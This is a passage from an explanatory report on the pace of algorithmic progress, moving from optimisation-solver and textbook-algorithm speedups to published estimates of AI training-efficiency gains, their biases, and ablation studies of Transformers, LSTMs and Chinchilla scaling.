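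Koch and colleagues extended the comparison to 2020, using the fastest available solver for each problem at both dates. Over the two decades, hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms improved about 9-fold for linear programming and about 50-fold for mixed-integer programming. Some of the algorithmic gain depended on newer hardware, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores at once and most of the old ones could use only one. The gains also varied widely between problems. In a table of nine selected mixed-integer problems, the combined gain from hardware and software ranges from 33-fold to nearly 44,000-fold. For one of these problems, the number of branches of possibilities the solver had to search fell from 28,354 to one.

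These averages leave out some of the most useful progress, because a problem that nobody could solve before has no earlier solving time for comparison. When researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables in 2008, no solver could handle it. A year later, a solver finished it in 139 days, and by about 2021, newer software on a much larger computer solved it in 16.5 hours.

Bixby found essentially no improvement in the standard linear programming algorithms after 2004, about when processor clock speeds levelled off. This may be a coincidence, but Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests the two might be linked because researchers may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to try them. If so, algorithms for single processors should improve more slowly once single processors stop getting faster, while algorithms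 that spread the work over many processors keep improving. Linear programming fits this fairly well, because the methods that parallelise easily have increasingly beaten the older ones on large problems. The delayed breakthrough of 1998 fits less well, since many of its ideas already existed but had not been built into a product. If the link is real, forecasters cannot treat hardware and algorithms as independent sources of growth, because a slowdown in one would eventually slow the other.

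### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that PCAST had drawn a conclusion about many areas from linear solvers alone. They went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each made up of methods for solving the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with problem size. On average, a family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm.

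Just under half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone found a method whose number of steps grows far more slowly than the old method's, which multiplied with every item added. In the 110 families where progress could be compared with hardware, the result depended heavily on n, the number of items in the problem.

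| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family has improved faster than hardware only for problem sizes (n) of about a trillion or more. So the PCAST claim that algorithms have vastly outpaced processors holds for some problems, but not for the typical problem at any ordinary size.

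The yearly rates are averages over long periods, and most years brought no improvement. One family of algorithms, for example, finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps. Researchers cut this to n², then to n log n, and in 1982 to n. Extrapolating the trend of those five years would have failed, because any method has to look at each of the n numbers at least once. Other families may have hit similar limits. Sherry and Thompson found that improvements have become rarer since the 1970s, when researchers improved about a third of the known families. They say the easy discoveries may also be gone, or researchers may have moved on to methods that give approximate answers.

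Grace, by contrast, thought that progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth over several years. The findings are compatible because she studied whole programs, whose developers combine many small changes, while Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in how the computation required grows with the size of the problem. Progress that is smooth on average can also include jumps. In Grace's data, the ratings of chess programs rose steadily for decades, but almost all the progress after 2006 came in one step around 2008, when a new version of Rybka appeared.

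Counting steps this way ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that takes fewer steps by this count can still be slower in practice. This is true of the best known methods for multiplying very large matrices, which nobody has ever used, as far as Sherry and Thompson know. But in the 65% of families where they could check the constants, they found no general tendency for newer algorithms to have larger ones. The survey also covers only algorithms guaranteed to give an exact answer. This excludes the training of neural networks, which makes it a more serious limit for AI forecasts.

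### Why larger problems gain more

In sorting, the value of discovering a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem. A simple method such as bubble sort takes about n² steps to sort n items, while merge sort takes about n log₂ n. Switching to merge sort therefore cuts the number of steps by a factor of about n / log₂ n.

| Items to sort | n² steps | n log₂ n steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
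| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | 100x |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 20 million | 50,000x |

On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the slow method takes a thousandth of a second on the short list, so few people would notice the improvement. For the long list, the time falls from about 17 minutes to a fiftieth of a second. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would need 13 years to match the first gain and 31 years to match the second.

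The choice of n can determine whether algorithms appear to improve faster than hardware. If the better method had arrived thirty years after the first, the average improvement would be 17% a year for the short list and 43% for the long one. A hardware trend that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year, which is much faster than the first rate but slightly slower than the second. Because people use faster computers to tackle larger problems, an old discovery becomes more valuable over time without anyone improving it. Researchers have found a similar dependence on scale in neural networks.

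### Wirth's law and Proebsting's law

Most people rarely use a computer to sort a million items, and the programs they do use may not seem to have become any faster. In his 1995 essay *A Plea for Lean Software*, Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, complained that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. He credited the remark to Martin Reiser, but people now call it Wirth's law. Wirth pointed out that a text editor had once fitted into 8,000 bytes of memory, while editors in 1995 needed a hundred times as much. He blamed developers who kept adding features and had little reason to make their programs efficient when customers would soon buy faster machines.

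Wirth's law is a complaint rather than a measured trend, and newer programs do more than older ones. Still, it points to a real gap in the evidence from algorithms, because developers may use the computation a better algorithm saves to add features or make their own work easier.

Compilers are a better test of steady progress, because they affect almost all software. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor and optimises them to run efficiently. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, proposed a simple way to estimate the total gain from research on these optimisations, which was to run a set of programs with and without them and compare the running times. He assumed that 36 years of work had made programs about four times faster, which means a doubling in speed every 18 years, or 4% a year. Hardware was then improving by roughly 60% a year.

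Proebsting's numbers were rough assumptions, but a small test by Koch and colleagues points the same way. They ran the 2000 and 2019 versions of CPLEX on the same modern computer, using a part of the program that had apparently not changed. If compilers improved by 4% a year, the newer version should have been about twice as fast, but they found no measurable difference. The test may be unfair to compilers, because this part of CPLEX depends heavily on memory speed, which a compiler can do little about.

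## How fast AI training needs less computation

Nobody can calculate beforehand how much training a neural network needs to label, for example, 80% of a set of photographs correctly. Researchers therefore can't count steps, as Sherry and Thompson did, and have to infer progress from models that developers have already trained. Their estimates of how fast the computation needed for training falls have risen from about 1.7x a year for image recognition in the 2010s to between 3x and 60x a year for recent language models. Much of that rise comes from changes in what researchers measure.

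### Fixed targets and fitted equations

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it by each date. If that minimum falls from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³ in two years, efficiency has grown tenfold, or about 3.2x a year. This method needs few assumptions, but it uses only the few models that set records, and the estimated rate can change with the chosen level.

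The alternative is to collect many models of different sizes and dates, and fit an equation that predicts performance from compute, amount of data and date. The coefficient on the date measures how much models improve for reasons other than size. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that this averages over many levels of performance to give a single growth rate. But the method needs a lot of data, and it assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

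### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used a fixed target, the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In their version, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, took public code for more than a dozen later networks, trained each from scratch, and noted when it first matched AlexNet. To calculate the compute used, they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images in the collection and the number of passes through it.

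By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. The efficiency gain came partly from needing fewer passes through the photographs and partly from using less compute per pass, in proportions that varied widely.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total gain |
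|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11x | 0.38x (each pass cost more) | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

These figures depend on small choices. The learning rate controls how much a network changes after each batch of examples, and the standard recipe cut it tenfold after 30 passes. Many networks matched AlexNet at exactly that point. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually instead, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, with little effect on final accuracy. The gain also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, so if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

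Other tasks improved faster. On a standard translation test, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, which means efficiency doubled every six months. Efficiency rose 8-fold in a year for the board game Go and 5-fold in two months for the video game Dota 2, although each gain came from a single research group improving its own recent system. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have chosen a rate of improvement anywhere from 1.7x a year to several times that, depending on the task.

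Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress in image recognition, because this kind of measurement starts only after some model has reached the target. It leaves out AlexNet's improvement over older methods, which might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match it.

### Estimating progress from many models

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed that the measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the accuracy target. They estimated that the compute required for a network's single best guess to be right 60% of the time halved every 7.7 months. The halving time was 6.7 months for a target of 80% and 0.67 months for 88%. An older network could have reached an easy target with somewhat more compute, but it might never reach a hard one at any practical size, so nearly all the improvement on the hard target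 counts as algorithmic.

To avoid choosing a target accuracy, they fitted an equation to over a hundred vision models. In this equation, accuracy depends on a compute term and a data term, and both can improve with time. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, within a range of about 1.4 to 8.

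That is nearly twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to AlexNet being an easy target. But they find a halving time of under eight months even near AlexNet's accuracy, which is about 63% on their measure, so the target can explain only a little of the gap. Another likely cause is that Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet from better initial settings than the original had, which made the oldest network look more efficient than it was in 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu used only results published at the time.

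Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that someone had tested on passages from Wikipedia or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Performance was the model's loss, or prediction error. Their equation, slightly simplified, is

L = A × N^(−α) × e^(−a × t) + B × D^(−β) × e^(−b × t).

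Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the number of years since a base date. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as the model and its training text grow, and the coefficients a and b describe how quickly it falls over time. A and B are constants that differ between the tests.

Suppose two models have the same N and D, but one came out a year later and has a lower loss. Size cannot account for the difference, so the fit attributes it to the date. Two models from the same month but of different sizes show how much the loss falls with size alone. Comparing the two effects converts a year of progress into an equivalent increase in size. For data, the conversion works like this:

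growth rate of data efficiency = b / β = 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.9 a year.

A continuous growth rate of 0.9 multiplies the effective amount of data by e^0.9, or about 2.5, each year. For parameters, the same calculation gives a rate of 0.004 / 0.068, or a gain of about 6% a year. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D units of compute, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data, so the two gains multiply to about 2.6x a year. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamples of their data and found that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months at the median, which is a gain of 2.7x a year. Other researchers usually round this to 3x. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains between 6.3x and 1.8x a year.

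Neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Nearly all the progress came from using data better in some resamplings and from using parameters better in others, but the sum of the two coefficients was positive in 95% of the resamplings. The overall rate of progress is therefore much better established than how it divides between data and parameters. The choice of equation made little difference to the central estimate of the halving time. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the equation, and the ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

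They also checked the result against fixed targets. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, halved every 5.9 months. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a model from the same year with a fairly similar loss, halved every 14.9 months. The fitted rate falls between these, but halving times for such similar targets should not differ by a factor of 2.5, so each estimate evidently depends heavily on which few models were used to make it.

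The fitted trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues observed no gain half that large between any two models in their data. Developers of early language models used little compute, so nobody has an old model large enough for such a comparison. The estimate depends on the assumption that methods from 2014 would have kept improving at the fitted rate at sizes no one tried. Developers also tended to introduce better methods and larger models together, so it is hard to separate their effects with any equation.

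### Catch-up progress since 2023

Even the latest of these studies ends in 2023, covers only pre-training, and measures text prediction rather than the ability to do tasks. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates a much higher rate. The analysis is by Aaron Scher of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

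Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). He took thirteen levels of the index, from 5 to 65 points, and for each level picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. He then fitted a line through these models to get a yearly rate of progress for that level. The median rate was 16x. An average that gave more weight to levels with better data was 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Required compute would halve every 2.9 months at the lower rate and every 2 months at the higher one.

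A single level, 45 points, raises the weighted average from about 25x to 57x. The fitted rate at that level is about 30,000x a year, because the record fell roughly 300-fold in less than seven months and the calculation extends that pace to a full year. Leaving the level out would hardly change the median of 16x, so the median is the safer summary.

A model can also wrongly set a record if someone underestimates its training compute, whereas an overestimate usually has no effect. Scher found that an early version of his analysis gave 200x a year because the database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, though weaker models had probably passed the lowest of these levels earlier and with less compute. Starting the lines for those levels from GPT-4 makes the later fall in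 compute look steeper.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The later model, which came 7.5 months after the earlier one, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, almost exactly as a rate of 60x a year would predict. Part of the advantage came from reasoning at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. But Scher found that the two models were close before post-training, so the tenfold saving does not depend entirely on the reasoning.

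In the comments on the version on the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that the wide spread of results made the method unreliable. Levels such as 45 points start with Grok 3, an xAI model that many people think used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspect model. The weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result.

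The two then made similar forecasts for the same test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that scored about 66, had taken an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 points with a twentieth of that compute, with an 80% interval from a half to a two-hundredth. The critic expected about a thirteenth, and both considered 3x a year too low for progress of this kind. The date has now passed, but judging the forecasts would require scores from the version of the index used in 2025, because 65 points means something different whenever the benchmarks change.

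### Why catching up differs from leading

Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, beyond what extra compute would have brought. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* illustrates the difference by comparing the methods of 2020 and 2024. Catch-up progress is the compute that the new methods save in matching a model from 2020, while progress at the frontier is the extra compute that the old methods would need to match a model from 2024. The two are equal only if new methods give the same proportional gain at every scale.

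Anyone with models' release dates, scores and compute estimates can measure catch-up progress. Measuring frontier progress directly would require training a huge model with outdated methods. Nobody does this, so researchers have to estimate the result from a scaling law fitted to smaller models.

Catch-up should be faster because a follower can train on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. If a laboratory uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a new model and then uses that model's answers to train a smaller one of similar ability with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, this will be recorded as a 33-fold gain, though the smaller model could not have existed without the larger. Distillation also does not let the laboratory use another 10²⁵ FLOP to train a much better model than the first. Even without distillation, a follower knows that the goal is achievable and often knows which methods worked.

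Frontier progress is sometimes faster, though. Old methods with steeply diminishing returns may need an almost unlimited amount of compute to match a new model. Hernandez and Brown suggested that DQN, an early game-playing system, might have needed a thousand times more compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo if it had been scaled up with no new ideas. Measurements of efficiency that began with AlphaGo would have left out that gain.

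Catch-up progress indicates how soon many developers will be able to afford to train what only the richest can train today. A forecaster who multiplies spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency should use the frontier rate for efficiency, not the catch-up rates of 16x or 60x.

### Published estimates and a best guess

In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 language-model study, reviewed the estimates for language models. Including their error bars, these range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says his guess might change from day to day.

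| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image recognition, from 2012 | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | language, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) |
| MIRI, catch-up only | language, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | Scher's own view: 20x, 2x–200x (80%) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | language, early 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

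With updated data, the 95% interval for the 2024 study is wider than the table shows, from 1.5x to 64x a year. The central figure is still 3x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also compared matched models directly and again found a very wide range.

Some of the extreme figures come from extending very short comparisons to a full year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million, over a year. This figure is not credible, because the comparison measures the gap between xAI's and OpenAI's methods that summer rather than a year of research.

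Ho checks the overall pace by comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The two models took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer one scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Ho uses other GPT models to see how much MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute, then estimates how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match the newer score. Spread over the five years between the models, the efficiency gain is 2x to 5x a year.

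Over a longer interval, the exact release dates of individual models matter much less. The range is still wide, because five years at 2x a year is a 32-fold gain and five years at 5x a year is more than 3,000-fold. The calculation also rests on one benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b reasons before answering while the GPT models used for the conversion do not. The result supports a rate of several times a year but gives little support to 10x in particular.

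Ho is somewhat more confident because different methods all give results consistent with rapid progress. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since several of the estimates, including Scher's, use Epoch AI's data on training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two outside estimates that offer some support, a 2025 guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3x based on prices. Amodei can see results that his company does not publish, but he gives no calculation in the quoted passage.

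### Whitfill's objection

The equation Ho and colleagues fitted assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one date. Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe, because it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory were equally efficient in 2025. Differences in efficiency would not bias the estimates if they were unrelated to model size, but developers decide how large a model to train partly based on how well their methods work in smaller tests.

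If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models do better for both reasons. The equation includes only the data, so the fit attributes the whole advantage to data and makes β too large. Datasets have also grown over the years, so the fit attributes too much of the historical improvement to that growth and too little to the date. Both errors reduce b / β, so the estimate of progress is too low.

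The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A company with excellent methods may lead the market with a modest dataset, while a rival uses a vast one to compensate for weaker methods. Extra data then seems to help very little, so the estimate of β is too small and the estimate of progress is too high.

To see how large the bias might be, Whitfill simulated models with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true gain in data efficiency of 45% a year. The estimated gain was only 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact size of the bias depends on how much he assumes developers differ in the quality of their methods.

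The direction of the real bias is unknown, but Whitfill found a hint that progress is overstated. Other researchers had estimated β at about 0.37 in experiments that varied the size of models and datasets but kept the methods fixed, while the fit to historical models gave 0.04. If 0.37 is right and b stays the same, the growth rate falls from 0.9 to about 0.1, and data efficiency improves by 10% a year instead of multiplying by 2.5. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies could differ for many other reasons.

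One such reason is that the exponents belong to different equations. The experimental equation includes L₀, the irreducible loss, so its exponent describes only how fast the removable part shrinks. The preferred equation of Ho and colleagues has no L₀, so its exponent describes the whole loss, which must fall more slowly. This makes the factor of nine weaker evidence of bias, but it is still some evidence, because the exponents hardly changed when Ho and colleagues added an L₀ to their equation, though their data are poor at estimating L₀. Their explanation for the gap is that about 80% of the models with known compute lie in a range of sizes where laws with small and large exponents look much alike.

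Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, but he still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because of the other methods and case studies such as GPT-3. These do not depend on Whitfill's equation, but they can have a similar problem. For example, a line through record-setting models also mixes changes over time with differences between developers, as the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 shows. Whitfill has also co-written a statistical estimate, which Ho lists at 3x a year with a 95% interval of 2x to 40x, so Whitfill has not arrived at a very low figure himself.

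The best remedy would be experiments in which researchers assign methods and amounts of compute themselves, instead of using the combinations developers chose. Ho and Whitfill argued for such experiments in a November 2025 article, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. Experiments would remove the bias, but researchers can rarely afford to run them at the scale of leading models, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that gains measured on small models can be far smaller than those at large scale.

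### Post-training and benchmark scores

None of these estimates captures post-training properly, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. The effect on each estimate depends on how researchers measured performance. Ho and colleagues measured only text prediction, so their 2.7x excludes gains from post-training. Scher used benchmark scores, which post-training raises, but his compute figures mostly cover pre-training. If a developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and the same amount on post-training, but the database lists only the first, the model looks twice as efficient as it is.

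Scher thinks that post-training was a small share of the total for most of his models, but this assumption becomes less safe as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. The available figures for post-training are incomplete. Ho's review lists gains equivalent to 5x to 30x the compute for individual techniques, and roughly 10x for the early reasoning models on tests of science and mathematics. These are one-time gains. The only yearly rate he lists is 3x, which Anthropic calls an informal estimate in its safety policy and does not explain.

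Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks. They can train on questions that resemble the test, and sometimes the test questions themselves end up in the training text. A small new model may then match a large old one's score without being as useful, so estimates based on scores will exaggerate progress. Ho lowers his estimate only slightly to account for this, because models generalise to some extent beyond what developers tune them for, but he says he does not know how to quantify the effect. The problem is worst for catch-up estimates, which always compare a newer model with an older one whose developers had less opportunity to train it for the same test.

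### Five years at different rates

Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take one chip running at 10¹⁵ operations a second about 16,000 years. The table shows how much each of the competing rates would reduce both figures in five years.

| Yearly gain | Gain after five years | Compute to match Grok 4 | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 32x | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 500 years |
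| 3x | 243x | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 65 years |
| 10x | 100,000x | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 58 days |

If the compute needed to match Grok 4 fell by 2x a year for five years, the training would still require a large cluster of chips for months. At 10x a year, a hobbyist with a single chip could do it, given enough time. That would take about a sixtieth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which makes it hard to believe that 10x can continue for five years at a fixed level of performance. At 50x a year, the top of Ho's interval, the single chip would finish in under half an hour. Ho's interval describes the current pace, so extending it for five years means assuming that the pace will hold.

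If efficiency gains of 2x, 3x or 10x a year also hold at the frontier, and training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the effective compute used to train the most capable models will grow 10x, 15x or 50x a year. After five years it would be about 100,000, 760,000 or 310 million times what it was. The forecast is therefore about 3,000 times larger with efficiency gains of 10x a year than with 2x, whereas it varies by a factor of about eight across Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute.

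## Where the measured efficiency gains come from

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years apart. Ho's best guess is that efficiency now grows by 10x a year. If it had grown that fast throughout those six years, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms do not look very different. He suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data, and that a few improvements may become more valuable as models grow. Researchers have tested both ideas in small experiments, where they can change one thing at a time.

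### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation experiment removes or replaces part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced its modern components with older ones and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

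| Newer component | What it does | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier normalisation | keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser | decides how to adjust each parameter | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding | represents the order of the words | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation | determines how each unit responds to its input | 1.17x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | under 1.05x |

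Four of these changes, all except the optimiser, separate a modern Transformer from one built roughly as in 2017. If their gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, they measured a difference of only 1.33 times. In a longer comparison that started from the LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer, the total gain they measured was also smaller than the product of the separate gains, at 7.9 times instead of 21.7.

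A likely reason is that designers choose components to work together. An old component may do worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for, so swapping it in alone exaggerates the gain from its replacement. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the 1.33x and 7.9x come from lines fitted through many training runs, while individual runs give 2.7x and 5.9x. Both of these are still below the products, so a forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will probably overestimate the total. Papers that introduce an improvement also tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do.

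Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other research for three improvements they had not tested: 2x for a design called mixture-of-experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into pieces. This brought the total gain to about 76x. The trend fitted by Ho and colleagues in 2024 implies a gain of 22,000x, about 290 times as much.

### LSTMs and Transformers at different scales

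Most of the missing factor may come from the size of the experiments. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one piece at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, which has to hold everything it uses from earlier in the text. A Transformer, introduced in 2017, can use all the earlier pieces in its input and calculate which ones matter for the next prediction.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes on the same collection of web text and fitted a scaling law to each:

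L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α).

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The removable loss, the part above 1.9, therefore falls faster for the Transformer as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute the LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute C:

gain = constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × C^0.39.

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The total gain is 7.9x for Transformers trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 20x for those trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Even the larger gain is less than the 32-fold increase in transistors that Moore's law would give in ten years, so for models of that size, algorithms have improved more slowly than chips.

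The smaller changes hardly affected the scaling exponent. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, and changing the optimiser also made little difference. The gains from these changes stay roughly constant as models grow, while the gain from replacing the LSTM keeps rising.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla proportions

The second change whose value grows with scale is in how developers divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any additional compute on a larger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at roughly similar rates, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way.

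The DeepMind team summarised its results in a formula for the loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

N is again the number of parameters, and D is now the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that a model reads. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the two recipes compare as follows.

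| Recipe | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The Kaplan model is so large that adding parameters would barely lower its loss, but it was trained on too little text. Its removable loss is 0.53, compared with 0.43 for the Chinchilla model. A developer using the Chinchilla proportions could reach the Kaplan model's loss with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, an efficiency gain of 3.7x.

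Under the same formula, the recipes are about equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the gain is about 7x at 10²³ FLOP. This helps explain why nobody corrected the proportions for two years. The mistake wasted little compute until training runs became large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

### Reconstructing the gain up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute level of 2023. That figure comes from a trend through many notable models, so the largest models of that year used far more. The reconstructed efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

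| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan proportions | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla proportions | 3.7x | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6x | 12% |

The shares are logarithmic because the factors multiply, so two successive 10x gains each account for half of a 100x gain. By this measure, two changes account for 88% of eleven years of progress. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained in the 22,000x gain implied by the 2024 trend. It could come from better data or from innovations that were not included.

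This result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the reconstruction extends the Transformer line to about 65,000 times that compute. The LSTM line has to extend further, because an LSTM would need over a thousand times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the same loss. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger and the lines are held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from a factor of 485 to a factor of 35,860. If the lines are not held fixed anywhere within the measured range, the same changes in the gap give a range from 17 to 2.16 million.

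The Transformer's slope is fairly reliable, since another group had found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 in similar experiments. The LSTM's slope is much less reliable, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and published very little about scaling up LSTMs. Better settings might therefore reduce the gap, though Gundlach and colleagues tried a two-layer LSTM and it performed worse than the one-layer version at every size. Earlier studies of other tasks disagree. One found a steeper slope for Transformers in speech, while another compared Transformers with LSTM hybrids in translation and found little difference.

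Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes accounted for most of the gain under every variation they tried, so this finding is more reliable than the figure of 3,360x.

### Growth that depends on the reference

If an improvement's value grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise every year even if the method stays the same. For example, a developer might train a larger model each year with the same recipe, a modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts. Mixture-of-experts sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so the model can have more parameters without using more FLOP per token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design halves the compute needed at every scale, compared with a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

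The efficiency gain over a dense Transformer stays at 2x from year to year, but the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs get larger. The fitted exponents give this rate if training compute grows about 3.5x a year, since 3.5^0.39 is about 1.63.

| Year | Training compute | Efficiency against a dense Transformer | Efficiency against an LSTM (first year = 1) |
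|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 2x | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5x | 2x | 1.6 |
| 3 | 43x | 2x | 4.3 |
| 5 | 525x | 2x | 11.5 |

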